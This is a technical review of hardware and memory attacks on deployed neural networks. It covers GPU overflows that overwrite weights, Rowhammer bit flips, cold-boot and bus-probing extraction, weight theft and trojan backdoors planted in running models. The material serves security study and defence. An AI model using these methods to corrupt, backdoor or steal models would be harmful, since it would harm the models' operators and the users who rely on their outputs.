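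A lack of known attacks is still poor evidence that none have happened. CISA assessed the ExecuTorch flaw in the week it was published, and the entry shows no later assessment. Many small devices also keep few logs. A doorbell that crashes may restart, and its owner cannot easily tell whether it missed a visitor because of corrupted activations or an ordinary model error. Demonstration exploits can also shorten the time before real attacks begin. For FatFs, SC Media's *7 vulnerabilities found in widely used FatFs library* (2026) reported on 6 July that no attacks were known but that such exploits were already public.

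The number of reported flaws is a poor measure of a library's safety, because a library with none may be well written or may not have been examined closely. runZero's researchers examined FatFs in 2017, by hand and with several days of fuzzing, and found nothing compelling. In March 2026 they used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to build a new fuzzer, which found flaws that the earlier work had missed.

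CVE entries identify a library and its affected versions, but they rarely specify which devices contain it, whether those devices ever run the faulty function, or whether outsiders can supply the file it reads. They also cover some kinds of memory much better than others. Almost all the entries here concern heap or stack memory in RAM, because someone is clearly responsible for fixing a missing bounds check. Leakage through power use or exposed wires often has no single line of code to correct. None of these entries records an attacker changing the weights of a deployed model. Researchers have instead studied that effect by planting overflows in GPU programs.

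## Experiments in which an overflow changes a model's weights

One oversized image can change the weights of a model running on an Nvidia GPU, so that every later user gets predictions from the altered model. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) demonstrated this on several models in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, reducing one model's accuracy from 93.64% to 0.09%. Because they added the flaw to the software themselves and used a server, their work is good evidence of what an overflow can do once it exists, but much weaker evidence about how common such overflows are or about small devices.

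### Three kinds of GPU memory

A GPU runs the same function in thousands of threads at once, each working on its own part of the data, and the programmer divides the threads into blocks. CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for GPUs, extends C and C++ and, like them, does not check whether an access stays inside its buffer. A CUDA program mostly uses three kinds of memory:

- Global memory is in the GPU's DRAM. All of the program's threads can use it, and its contents last until the program frees them. It holds the weights.
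- Local memory is also in DRAM, but each thread has its own portion, which holds its stack.
- Shared memory is a scratchpad on the chip, which the threads of one block use together.

Earlier studies had shown that an overflow could corrupt other data in the same kind of memory. Guo and colleagues tested whether an overflow could also cross from one kind to another, and found that this depends on which instruction accesses the memory. The GPU has specialised instructions for each kind of memory and general-purpose instructions that work with all three. The specialised instructions for local and shared memory use 24-bit addresses, which are too short to refer to anything outside that memory. The general-purpose instructions use full 49-bit addresses.

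| Where the overflowing buffer is | Memory within reach of a specialised instruction | Memory within reach of a general-purpose instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Global memory | Global memory and any active thread's local memory | All three kinds |
| Local memory | The same thread's local memory | All three kinds |
| Shared memory | The same block's shared memory | All three kinds |

Global memory instructions can reach local memory because every piece of local memory has two addresses. Threads normally use the same address for their own copies of a variable, and the hardware uses each thread's number to find the right copy. The same bytes also have an ordinary address in the GPU's page table (its address-translation table). The hardware does not check the thread's number for that address, so one thread can use it to change another's stack.

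Nvidia does not publish these details, so Guo and colleagues worked them out by experiment. They do not claim to have every detail right, but they confirmed the overflows on five GPUs, from the Tesla V100 to the GeForce RTX 4090.

In practice, the compiler generally uses specialised instructions for local memory, so an overflow on the stack usually stays within one thread's stack. It can still be serious if the stack holds a return address, the location where the GPU continues when a function ends. Studies of older GPUs had concluded that an overflow could not easily reach return addresses. On newer GPUs, Guo and colleagues found them on the stack beside local variables, though only in some functions. The compiler keeps the return address in a register unless the function calls itself or has too many local variables for the registers, in which case it moves the address to the stack.

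### From an oversized image to altered weights

In the main experiment, the victim is an image-recognition service in a virtual machine with an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The service loads its weights into global memory when it starts. The attacker is a remote user who can only send images but knows where the weights are in memory.

The planted flaw is in a matrix-vector multiplication function, which the service might use to shrink images to the size the model expects. Each thread copies its share of the input into an array on its stack that holds 64 values, and the function does not check how many it copies. If a 256×512-pixel image gives each thread exactly 64 values, a 512×1024 image has four times as many pixels, so each thread copies 256 values and writes the last 192 past the end of the array.

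The extra values overwrite the thread's return address, and the attacker can choose them so that the GPU jumps to instructions that change the weights. The overflow itself does not reach the weights, which are in global memory. A modern CPU would make this attack harder, because its operating system normally marks each page of memory as either writable or executable. Guo and colleagues found no such separation on the GPUs they tested, which ran data as code and let programs overwrite code. The page table has a read-only setting, but Nvidia's driver did not use it. The setting worked when the researchers switched it on, which suggests that a driver could use it to protect weights as well as code.

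The service keeps one copy of the weights in memory for all requests because reloading them each time would be slow, so the altered weights remain. Later users who send ordinary images get wrong answers until the service reloads the model. Checking the model file on disk would not reveal the attack, because the file has not changed.

CUDA can randomise addresses, but this has no effect with the virtual GPU software that Guo and colleagues used, which is common in cloud services. An attacker who had studied one machine could therefore predict the addresses on another with the same GPU generation and CUDA version.

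### Chosen and unchosen values

Guo and colleagues changed weights in two ways. In the first, the image carried the attacker's own instructions, which could write any value. The second reused instructions from Nvidia's driver library that were already in GPU memory. The attacker could choose where these instructions wrote but not the value, which was whatever one register held.

The table gives the models' accuracy after each attack on the first layer. The first two models sort images into 10 classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The other two use 1,000 classes, where guessing would score about 0.1%.

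| Model | Before the attack | Chosen values, 10% of weights | Chosen values, all weights | Unchosen values, 10% of weights | Unchosen values, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 87.14% | 10.83% |
| VGG-19 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 9.66% | 74.90% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.97% | 58.21% | 44.35% | 84.93% | 65.33% |
| Vision transformer | 93.64% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 92.78% | 88.54% |

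The size of the new values explains most of the difference. Weights are usually small numbers, and a layer multiplies them by its inputs and adds up the results. Guo and colleagues controlled the values and wrote large numbers, and a single large weight can outweigh all the others in a sum. The register in the second attack happened to hold a small number close to the original weights, so ResNet-18 lost only 0.23 percentage points of accuracy when 10% of its first layer changed. When the whole layer changed, its filters probably all computed nearly the same thing, and accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing.

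That explanation does not cover every result. The vision transformer still scored 88.54% after values the attacker did not choose replaced its whole first layer, and ResNet-50 scored 44.35% with large values throughout. Guo and colleagues do not explain either figure. Defenders also cannot count on losses staying as small as they were in the second attack, because those losses depended on what one register contained, and a large number there could have done far more damage.

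Only a tiny part of each model had to change. In the standard ResNet-50, the first layer has 9,408 of about 25.6 million weights, so 10% of that layer is roughly 940 weights, or 0.004% of the model.

Guo and colleagues also tested three sizes of Flan-T5, a language model, on multiple-choice questions with four options. Overwriting weights with values the attacker chose reduced all three models to the accuracy of guessing, which is 25%. Overwriting weights across the first layer with values the attacker did not choose lowered the largest model's accuracy from 42.0% to 35.0% and the smallest model's from 29.5% to 28.2%. The smallest model's accuracy had less room to fall because it was already close to 25%.

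### Whether real software has such flaws

Guo and colleagues found no overflow of this kind in the AI frameworks they used, but they were not looking for one. They expect exploitable flaws to exist because CUDA is so similar to C and C++. Earlier automated testing of the frameworks' GPU code found crashes and wrong results, but no memory errors that an attacker could clearly exploit.

The best evidence they cite is a 2017 study of other GPU software by Erb, Collins and Greathouse, which examined 175 programs from 16 collections of GPU benchmarks and found 13 buffer overflows in seven of the programs (4%). Some of the overflows closely resembled the planted flaw. This doesn't establish the rate in AI services, however. Benchmark programs mostly run on inputs their developers supply, so an overflow can go unnoticed for years without giving attackers a chance to exploit it. A widely used framework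 gets more testing, but it also has far more GPU functions and often handles files from strangers.

ExecuTorch and Arm NN both calculated or checked sizes incorrectly, which makes the planted flaw more plausible. But their flaws were in CPU code. An attacker who found a similar mistake in GPU code would also need a function that keeps its return address on the stack, or some other way to reach the weights.

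### From corrupted predictions to control of the host

According to Guo and colleagues, Park and others published the first attack on AI frameworks through GPU memory in 2021. The attack made the predictions of models in TensorFlow, CNTK and Caffe no better than guessing. Park's group used two older desktop cards, the GTX 950 and GTX 1050, and found that programs could overwrite GPU code. Like earlier researchers, they thought that return addresses were hidden, but the 2024 experiments showed that this is wrong for newer cards.

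*CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) examined how much an attacker could do by reusing existing instructions, even if a future GPU prevented data from running as code. On a Quadro T400, a small workstation card, they found 278 usable instruction sequences in Nvidia's runtime library, compared with the 52 that Guo and colleagues had found. By combining these with shorter fragments, they could carry out any computation. An attacker who can do that can calculate a value before writing it, so the attacker in the 2024 experiment probably could not choose the values written because of a limit in that attack, not in the method. Roels and colleagues reported no tests of a model's accuracy, and they too assumed that the program already contained a memory flaw.

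Roels and colleagues also corrected two points in the earlier paper by Guo and colleagues. Guo and colleagues had written that Nvidia did not offer stack canaries, secret values that a function checks before it returns to see whether an overflow has changed the stack. Roels and colleagues found that Nvidia's compiler offers them as an option. They also found that address randomisation moves the driver library, which Guo and colleagues had described as staying at a fixed address.

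Neither protection was strong. The compiler left canaries out of functions whose largest buffer was 40 bytes or less. A failed check stopped the GPU function but not the program that had started it, and the next function used the same canary value. An attacker who can overwrite one byte at a time can therefore guess the seven random bytes in at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts. The random offset changed only when the program restarted and was the same for all the code, so one leaked address could reveal the rest.

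An overflow on the GPU may also affect the main processor. In *GHost in the Shell*, Roh, Choi and colleagues studied a Linux feature that lets GPU functions use a program's ordinary memory without first copying the data. Recent Nvidia drivers switch it on by default, even for programs that were not designed to use it. They showed that an attacker who had compromised a GPU function could locate the program's data, overwrite a return address or function pointer, and make the main processor run code of the attacker's choice.

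They reported the problem to Nvidia in June 2025. Their attack on the PyTorch framework again assumed a flaw in one of its GPU functions, although Roh and colleagues note that testers have found several memory errors in Nvidia's own GPU libraries. An attacker who controls the main program can change weights and read other users' inputs, including data that never reaches the GPU.

### Changing the weights of a running program

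An attacker who already controls the device does not need an overflow to change a model's weights. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Costales, Mao and colleagues assumed that the attacker had administrator rights and a copy of the model. They used ordinary features of Windows and Linux to change weights in a running TensorFlow program. They wanted the model to work normally unless the input contained a trigger, such as four bright pixels in the corner of a picture. A model changed in this way is called a trojan or backdoored model.

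To find suitable values, they retrained a copy of the model on normal and triggered examples, changing only a few influential weights. They then wrote the new values into the running program. In a model that reads handwritten digits, changing 100 adjacent weights in each of four layers made it read 98.60% of triggered images as a 5. Accuracy on normal images fell only from 99.24% to 98.24%.

A steering model needed even fewer changes. Altering ten adjacent weights in each of its ten layers, at most 100 of 2.1 million, made it steer to the right on 99.73% of triggered images. Costales and colleagues counted any angle within 30 degrees of the target as a success, so 33.16% of the images already met this test before the attack. Accuracy on normal images did not fall. The largest model they tested, an image classifier with 45.9 million weights, needed changes to about 0.002% of them. With 1%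 of the training set, the attack met the researchers' threshold for success on three of the four models and narrowly missed it on the fourth.

An operator would probably notice a model that had fallen to the level of guessing, but might never notice a trigger. The small changes that install a trigger would also be unlikely to crash the program, since it would still be doing valid arithmetic. An overflow that let an attacker write chosen values could in principle make the same changes, but neither group tested this.

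In October 2026 the security company Stealthium described a similar laboratory attack, in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupted its answers (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026, *Hands Off*). The module ran inside the victim's own software, so it did not need an overflow. Stealthium argues that security tools focused on the main processor miss such changes, and it sells a product to detect them.

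### Bit flips in DRAM

Rowhammer changes memory without an out-of-bounds write. DRAM stores bits as electrical charge in rows of cells, and reading the same rows rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows enough to flip bits. An attacker's program can therefore change data it has no permission to write while accessing only its own memory. *TBT* (2019) used this idea to insert a trojan into a deployed model by flipping a few bits in its weights.

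In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in a GPU's memory this way. They found eight flips in the parts of an Nvidia RTX A6000's memory that they tested. They placed a victim's weights in a vulnerable location and, with a single flip per model, reduced the accuracy of five image models to below 1%, in one case from 80% to 0.1%.

Flipping one bit can have a large effect because the models used 16-bit floating-point weights, in which a group of bits called the exponent sets the number's scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a typical small weight multiplies it by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. This has the same effect as the large values that Guo and colleagues wrote through their overflow.

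Rowhammer works even if the victim's code has no mistakes, and bounds checks do not stop it. However, the attacker has to run a program on the same GPU and can flip only the bits that are vulnerable in that particular card's memory. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100. An overflow requires a flaw in the software, but a remote user can trigger it and change thousands of weights.

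GPUBreach, a 2026 attack from the University of Toronto, combined bit flips with memory-safety flaws. The bit flips corrupted the GPU's page tables, which let the attacker read and change anything in the GPU's memory, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. The attacker then exploited memory-safety flaws in Nvidia's driver to take control of the whole computer, as Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* explains. The attack could start from a GPU program with no special privileges.

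Lin and colleagues recommended error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair a single flipped bit, and estimated that it would slow inference on the A6000 by up to 10%. But in August 2026, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported that an attack called GPUThor had defeated error correction on that card and gained full control of the host computer.

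### Jetson boards, phones and microcontrollers

Guo, Park, Roels, Lin and their colleagues did not use embedded GPUs. Costales and colleagues tested Windows and Ubuntu, a desktop and server version of Linux. These experiments therefore did not show an overflow changing a model's weights on a Jetson board, a phone or a microcontroller. How much of the work applies to an embedded system depends on the device.

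Jetson boards are the embedded systems closest to the hardware on which Guo and colleagues confirmed their findings. The GPU in the Jetson Orin modules runs CUDA programs and belongs to the same Ampere generation as the RTX 3080 and A100 they used. A similar flaw could well be exploitable on a Jetson, but the attacker would have to send it an oversized input. A factory camera wired to the board always sends images of the same size, while a board that accepts pictures over a network gives an outsider more control over the input. The board would probably not run the virtual GPU software that disabled address randomisation on the server, but an attacker could buy the same board and study its memory layout.

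The attack on the host that Roh and colleagues described requires the GPU to have valid addresses for the program's ordinary memory. On a Jetson, the driver and page tables determine whether it does, so sharing DRAM between the processor and GPU does not by itself make the board vulnerable. Whether the attack works there would have to be tested on the board itself.

The attack by Costales and colleagues needs less adaptation, at least for models that run on the main processor. They expected it to work unchanged on any Linux system, and noted that Android and many embedded devices use Linux. An attacker would still need root privileges. If the model ran on a GPU or NPU, the working copy of the weights might be in memory that their search would not cover.

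Phones mostly use GPUs from Qualcomm, Arm or Apple, whose instructions and drivers differ from Nvidia's, so the table showing which memory each overflow can reach does not apply to these GPUs. Rowhammer may be more relevant to phones. Lin and colleagues list LPDDR4, a low-power DRAM common in phones, among the types of memory in which researchers have studied Rowhammer, but a bit flip would still have to hit a weight that matters to the model's output.

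Rowhammer affects DRAM, so it does not threaten a microcontroller-based doorbell that keeps everything in flash and SRAM. An overflow also cannot directly overwrite the doorbell's weights in flash, so the experiments are more relevant to devices that copy their weights into RAM, as OpenMV's cameras sometimes do.

The amount of damage would also be different, so the accuracy figures from the server experiments cannot predict how far the doorbell's accuracy would fall. The first layer of the doorbell's person detector has only 3 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 216 weights, so 10% of them is about 22. Models for microcontrollers often store each weight as an 8-bit integer, from −128 to 127, which rules out the enormous values that ruined the server models. An attacker might do more harm by changing the scale factors that convert those integers back to real values, because each factor affects many weights.

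## Experiments that read models from external memory and the memory bus

A model is easier to copy once its data leaves the processor's chip. DRAM usually has its own package, and a bus (a set of wires for addresses, commands and data) connects it to the processor. Researchers have copied model data from DRAM in three main ways.

| Method | Access the attacker needs | What the experiments recovered |
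|---|---|---|
| Cold boot: reading DRAM after a power cut | The device in hand, and a way to restart it | Structure and nearly exact weights |
| Bus probing: recording memory requests | The device in hand and running, with reachable wires between chips | Structure, and ratios between weights and biases on some accelerators |
| Rowhammer used for reading | A program on the same computer, no physical access | Most weights, in whole or in part |

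A doorbell that keeps everything in its microcontroller's flash and SRAM has no external DRAM or memory bus to attack. Wood (2023) notes in *Overview of Modern Memory Security Concerns* that built-in RAM makes the bus much harder to reach, although an open debug port may give an attacker another way in. These experiments matter more for phones, edge computers and microcontroller boards with external memory.

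### Reading DRAM after a power cut

The charge that stores each bit in DRAM leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it constantly. Without power the charge fades within seconds, but cold slows the loss to minutes or hours. According to *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, Halderman and others first used this effect to recover encryption keys in 2008.

Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *DeepFreeze*, used a cold boot attack to copy models from an edge device. Their target was a Raspberry Pi Model B+, a small computer from 2014, connected to Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator. The Pi reads the model file, decrypts it if necessary and sends it to the stick, so a readable copy sits in the Pi's main memory. This memory is DRAM, although the paper calls it SRAM. The researchers chilled it, restarted the Pi with their own software and copied the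 contents, which the start-up code had not cleared. The equipment cost less than $10.

Won and Bhasin point out in *Are Cold Boot Attacks Still Feasible* that the Pi's memory is stacked on its processor, so an attacker can't move it to another machine. Restarting the device in place avoids that problem.

Data recovery depended largely on temperature. The team recovered about 99.96% of the data at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C, and only 62% at −10 °C. Random guessing would get about half the bits right. The chip also warmed quickly in an ordinary room. Repeating the attack did not help much, because errors tended to recur in the same cells. A majority vote over five copies left the error rate at about 0.04%.

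The model's structure was easy to repair because it was in a text file with a fixed grammar, which made damaged words and missing tags easy to spot. Won and colleagues restored the file in all 100 attempts on each of six small image models. The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers with no such grammar, so the researchers assumed that trained weights lie between −5 and 5 and repeatedly halved any value outside that range until it fit. This works because an error in the exponent usually produces an absurdly large or small value, as in the Rowhammer experiments. Errors in the sign or the fraction remained but did little harm, and the copies lost at most 0.5% of the original models' accuracy.

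The researchers also tested error rates from earlier cold-boot studies, in which 1% of ones became zeros and 0.1% of zeros became ones. At these rates, some copies lost about 70% of their accuracy. The researchers repaired the copies with knowledge distillation. They gave the original model unlabelled images, recorded the probabilities it assigned to each class, and trained the damaged copy to match them. With 10,000 images from a different but similar collection, the best version of this method reduced the loss to between 3% and 8% for models that classify small colour photographs.

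Distillation requires querying a working victim device. It beat training a new model with the stolen structure. For one model, using 10% of the original training images, the loss was 3.6% with distillation and 34% with retraining from scratch. That comparison doesn't show how much the damaged weights contributed, because the distilled copy also learned from the victim's outputs.

A repaired copy behaves less like the original model than a low-error copy does. The researchers tested this with adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause a wrong answer. About 98% of the images that fooled the original also fooled a low-error copy, compared with 82–89% for a repaired copy. An attempt to reconstruct training examples from the copied weights gave erratic results.

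A cold boot attack copies whatever is in RAM, so it can expose camera frames and leftover activations as well as the weights. An earlier attack on a Raspberry Pi, which Won and colleagues adapted for this experiment, recovered image data.

More recent work shows that newer memory is still vulnerable. *Ice Ice Baby*, a 2023 talk at the REcon conference, presented a robot that chills and reads soldered memory chips in modern embedded devices. The robot's parts cost less than $1,000. The evidence about AI models is older. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on AI accelerators, still uses the 2021 experiment as its example of a cold-boot attack on an accelerator. Won and colleagues, who ran that experiment, left larger networks to future work.

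This version of the attack would have failed if the Pi's start-up code had cleared the memory. After learning of the problem in March 2021, Intel instead recommended running sensitive models in hardware enclaves, which many cheap host computers lack.

### What addresses on the bus reveal

Even when the data in DRAM is encrypted, a probe on the memory bus can record the address and time of each request, and whether it is a read or a write. In 2018 Hua, Zhang and Suh showed that these records are enough to work out most of the structure of a convolutional network, a common type of image model that slides small filters over a picture.

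Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, explain how the attack works. Each layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it back, so a read from recently written addresses marks the start of a new layer. Weights are easy to distinguish because the accelerator reads them but never writes them. Each block of data occupies consecutive addresses, so the range of addresses gives its size.

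The doorbell's person detector shows how much an attacker can learn from data sizes alone. Suppose its tensor arena and weights were in external DRAM, with one byte per value. During layer 3, a probe would record 18,432 bytes of input, 36,864 bytes of output and 128 bytes of weights, excluding biases (constants added to each result).

If the layer's input is square, its size is the side squared times the number of channels (values stored at each point). Only 12 shapes give 18,432 bytes, including 96×96×2, 48×48×8 and 24×24×32. The output has 14 possible shapes, so there are 168 combinations of input and output shapes.

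The weights rule out nearly all of them. An ordinary convolution has

filter side² × input channels × output channels

weights. Filters usually have an odd side, and the only odd number whose square divides 128 is 1. The two channel counts must therefore multiply to 128, which leaves four combinations:

| Input | Output | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 96×96×2 | 24×24×64 | Yes, if the filter moves four pixels at a time |
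| 48×48×8 | 48×48×16 | Yes |
| 24×24×32 | 96×96×4 | No, a 1×1 filter cannot enlarge a picture |
| 12×12×128 | 192×192×1 | No, for the same reason |

Timing can separate the remaining two candidates. The first needs 73,728 multiplications and the second, which is the real layer, needs 294,912, so the second should take about four times as long. An attacker who knows the camera's resolution also knows the input shape of the network's first layer, and can work forward from there, checking that each layer's output matches the next layer's input.

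The size of a layer's output doesn't always determine its dimensions. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, writes 9,216 values, which could be 6×6×256, 12×12×64, 4×4×576 or 3×3×1024. Hua and colleagues still narrowed the whole network to 24 possible structures. For SqueezeNet, a more compact network, they narrowed it to nine by assuming that its repeated modules were identical. An attacker can train each candidate briefly and discard those that learn poorly.

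This gives the attacker the model's architecture but not its weights. Training that architecture to a useful accuracy still takes data, which may be the developer's most valuable asset.

### Skipped zeros

Some accelerators leak more information because they save memory traffic by not writing zeros. Many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative results into zero, so they produce many zeros. The number of writes then depends on the values being processed, even if encryption hides those values.

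Hua and colleagues used this to learn about weights. In the simplest case, the attacker supplies an image in which only one pixel, x, is not zero. If w is the weight applied to that pixel and b is the bias, one output value is

max(0, wx + b).

The attacker varies x to find the point where the write appears or disappears. At that point, wx + b = 0, so w/b = −1/x. If the change comes at x = 0.4, the weight is −2.5 times the bias. A binary search finds each such point quickly, and varying other pixels reveals other weights in the filter.

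The attack finds only the ratio of weight to bias, because doubling both does not move the crossing point. It also requires precise control of the input, so the attacker would have to replace the sensor's signal rather than just hold pictures in front of the lens.

Skipping calculations can also reveal what a model is processing. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that predicted an embedded network's classifications from the time it saved by skipping multiplications by zero. They describe transformers, the networks behind most language models, as largely unexplored in side-channel research.

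*SparSEEty* (2026) extends the idea to language models on servers. Some systems save time by reading only the weights for neurons active for the current token. The attack tracks which blocks and pages of memory the system uses to work out which neurons are active, and from those infers the tokens. It works even though the model runs in a confidential virtual machine, which is meant to hide its data from the host computer. The attacker needs a privileged view of memory accesses from outside the virtual machine, but not a bus probe. A phone or edge computer that selects weights in the same way could leak similar information, although the attacker would need a different way to observe its memory.

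### GPUs and newer memory

Bus records from simple accelerators are easier to interpret than those from GPUs. On a GPU, one convolution can become more than ten functions, and a typical network can require between 65 and 1,500, according to *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* (2019). This makes it hard even to count the layers. The GPU also translates addresses in ways an observer doesn't know, and it reuses data on the chip, so some accesses never reach the bus.

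When an accelerator reuses data heavily, different layers can produce the same measurements. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) addresses this by using the reuse pattern as an additional clue to try to narrow many possible structures to a few.

In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that can still reach the bus in systems with faster DDR5 memory. It places a small circuit between a memory module and its socket. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that two similar attacks from the previous month worked only on older DDR4 memory, and that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

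TEE.fail exposes memory contents as well as addresses. Intel (2025) says the researchers recorded the encrypted forms of data that takes few different values and built a dictionary matching each form to its original value. Activations with many zeros might be vulnerable to the same method, but Intel's statement does not mention AI models. Intel does not promise protection against such physical attacks. AMD takes the same position and plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

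These attacks targeted server processors with removable memory modules. Phones and small edge computers usually have soldered memory, sometimes stacked on the processor, which leaves less room for a probe. Lee and colleagues conclude that bus snooping does not apply to memory in the same package as the processor. They note that some security designs for GPUs therefore treat high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which shares the GPU's package, as trusted.

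*CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise the layout of weights in GPU memory, argues against that trust. It argues that someone with physical access could still recover unencrypted weights from HBM by probing the hardware or bypassing the firmware, even on GPUs with confidential computing features. The paper describes this threat but does not report an actual theft. Still, the Raspberry Pi experiment supports the general point that stacking memory on a processor does not protect the memory's contents from every physical attack.

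### Inferring weights from neighbouring bits

Attackers can use Rowhammer to read memory as well as change it. A vulnerable DRAM cell is most likely to flip when the bits directly above and below it both have the opposite value. In *RAMBleed*, published in 2020, researchers used this effect to recover a cryptographic key. They hammered memory, checked whether one of their own bits had flipped, and inferred the victim's neighbouring bits from the result, without changing the victim's data.

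RAMBleed needed two copies of the secret, one on each side of the vulnerable cell, but AI software normally keeps only one copy of the weights in memory. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) needed only one copy because the attacker put a known bit on the other side. If the attacker's vulnerable cell contains 0 and the known bit is 1, a flip suggests that the victim's bit is also 1.

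The tests ran on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory and used image models in PyTorch. The attacker ran an ordinary program on the same computer and knew the model's structure, which a bus attack or another side channel might reveal. Only 0.017% of the memory cells were vulnerable, so the attack had to make the operating system move the weights repeatedly to bring different bits next to those cells.

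After about 4,000 rounds, the attack had recovered the top bit of more than 90% of ResNet-18's 11 million weights, and every bit of 55–63% of the weights in each layer. The weights were 8-bit numbers, so the top bit gave the sign and halved the range of possible values, and each successive bit halved it again.

Rakin and colleagues then trained a substitute model. They fixed the weights they knew completely, kept partly known weights within their possible ranges while pulling them towards the middle, and let the rest vary freely. They trained it on 4,096 labelled images, about 8% of the original training set. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on ten classes of small photographs. The last column shows the victim model's accuracy on adversarial images made with the substitute.

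| Information used | Attack time | Substitute's accuracy | Agreement with victim | Victim's accuracy on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | None | 72.68% | 73.59% | 62.58% |
| Top bits, 1,500 rounds | 3.9 days | 77.00% | 78.24% | 54.80% |
| Top bits, 4,000 rounds | 10.4 days | 88.65% | 90.60% | 2.21% |
| All usable bits, 4,000 rounds | 17.3 days | 89.15% | 90.64% | 1.89% |
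| The victim model itself | None | 93.16% | 100% | 0% |

The top bits provided almost all the benefit, although they made up only about 11.5% of the model's bits. Images designed using the substitute almost always fooled the victim, even though the substitute was not an exact copy. An attacker who wants to defeat a security camera may care more about fooling the victim than about the substitute's last few points of accuracy.

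The stolen bits helped more on some tasks than others. With 100 classes, they raised the substitute's accuracy from 32.81% to 59.80%, compared with 69.70% for the victim. For traffic signs, the substitute already reached 98.67% with only the structure and a little training data, so the stolen bits added less than one percentage point. The adversarial images were also less effective on traffic signs, leaving the victim with 43.50% accuracy.

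An attack lasting ten days is more plausible on an edge computer that runs continuously than on a phone. The attacker would also need to run a program on the target, and the target would need vulnerable DRAM and an operating system that moves weights to storage when memory runs short. Many small devices have this swapping turned off. DeepSteal did not test an embedded board.

*GPUBreach* (2026), the paper on the University of Toronto attack discussed earlier, describes how to steal weights faster by reading them directly from GPU memory instead of inferring them one bit at a time. The researchers copied weights from four families of language models with about 7 billion parameters each, taking up roughly 16 GB. They compared simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, with those of known models. The comparison reliably identified the family, even after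 further training had changed the weights.

That would tell an attacker which public model a company had adapted, but it would not give them a working copy of the company's version. The researchers left recovering a working model to future work. The attack also requires running a program on the same GPU while the victim's model stays loaded, which could happen on an edge computer that runs several applications.

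## Experiments that read data from caches, on-chip memory and enclaves

A probe on the memory bus cannot read data that never leaves the processor's chip, but other attacks may still expose it. Researchers have read data left by one program in a GPU's scratchpad, used tiny delays to work out which memory a program was using, copied the contents of caches and registers after a restart, and calculated a neural network's weights from the instructions it ran inside an enclave. Most of the experiments on small devices recovered cryptographic keys or test patterns, so their relevance to embedded models is partly inferred.

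### Data left in a GPU's scratchpad

Each compute unit in a GPU has a small scratchpad, typically 16–64 KB. OpenCL, a programming standard for many makers' GPUs, calls this scratchpad local memory. It corresponds to CUDA's shared memory, not its local memory. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that on many GPUs one program could read data that another had left in this memory.

Programs use the scratchpad for values they need repeatedly, such as a block of weights. A GPU usually finishes one function before it starts the next, even when the two belong to different programs. The affected GPUs did not clear the scratchpad between functions, so a function that read it before writing to it received the previous function's values. Models that share a tensor arena have the same problem, but this leak crossed the boundary that normally separates one user's programs from another's. The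 spy program needed no special privileges and only had to run computations on the same GPU while the victim was using it.

The team demonstrated the attack on a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, running in llama.cpp on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card. The card has 84 compute units with 64 KB of scratchpad each, so one reading could capture about 5.5 MB. Over the model's roughly 33 layers, that came to about 181 MB for each query. This included around 80 MB of weights, too little to copy the model but enough to recognise which public model it is, and an attacker could then download the complete weights.

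The spy program recovered the chatbot's replies using data from the model's last layer. This layer multiplies about 128 MB of weights by a list of values computed from the conversation so far, and the result determines the next token. The list takes only about 4 KB, so it fits entirely in the scratchpad. The spy program could multiply the stolen list by the public weights to get the same token as the victim. Repeating this for every token reproduced the reply closely. Some tokens were missing or duplicated because the spy program ran at the wrong moment, and occasionally it produced a related word instead of the correct one, such as the name of a different company.

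This was easier than attacking an unmodified product because the team had replaced llama.cpp's routine for the final multiplication with its own, which used the scratchpad in a more typical way. Trail of Bits says that a more complex calculation would work with the original routine. The method also relied on the model being public, since the attacker needed to download its last layer.

Phones limited the attack further because the team could not keep a spy app running on the GPU in the background while another app was in the foreground. The leak worked only when the two apps ran side by side or when someone switched quickly between them. Edge computers that run several programs may not have this restriction, since Trail of Bits saw the leak between users and between containers on Linux machines. The researcher who discovered the leak said many embedded AI systems may also be affected, according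 to a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

| GPU maker | Finding | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak confirmed | Optional mode in driver updates from May 2024 |
| Apple | Leak on some devices, including the M2 MacBook Air | In the A17 and M3 chips; one older iPad also appeared fixed |
| Qualcomm | Leak confirmed | Firmware update for some devices |
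| Imagination | None in Trail of Bits' tests, but Google found it on some GPUs | Driver kit released in December 2023 |
| Nvidia and Arm | Both companies said their devices were not affected | None needed |
| Intel | None on the hardware tested | None needed there |

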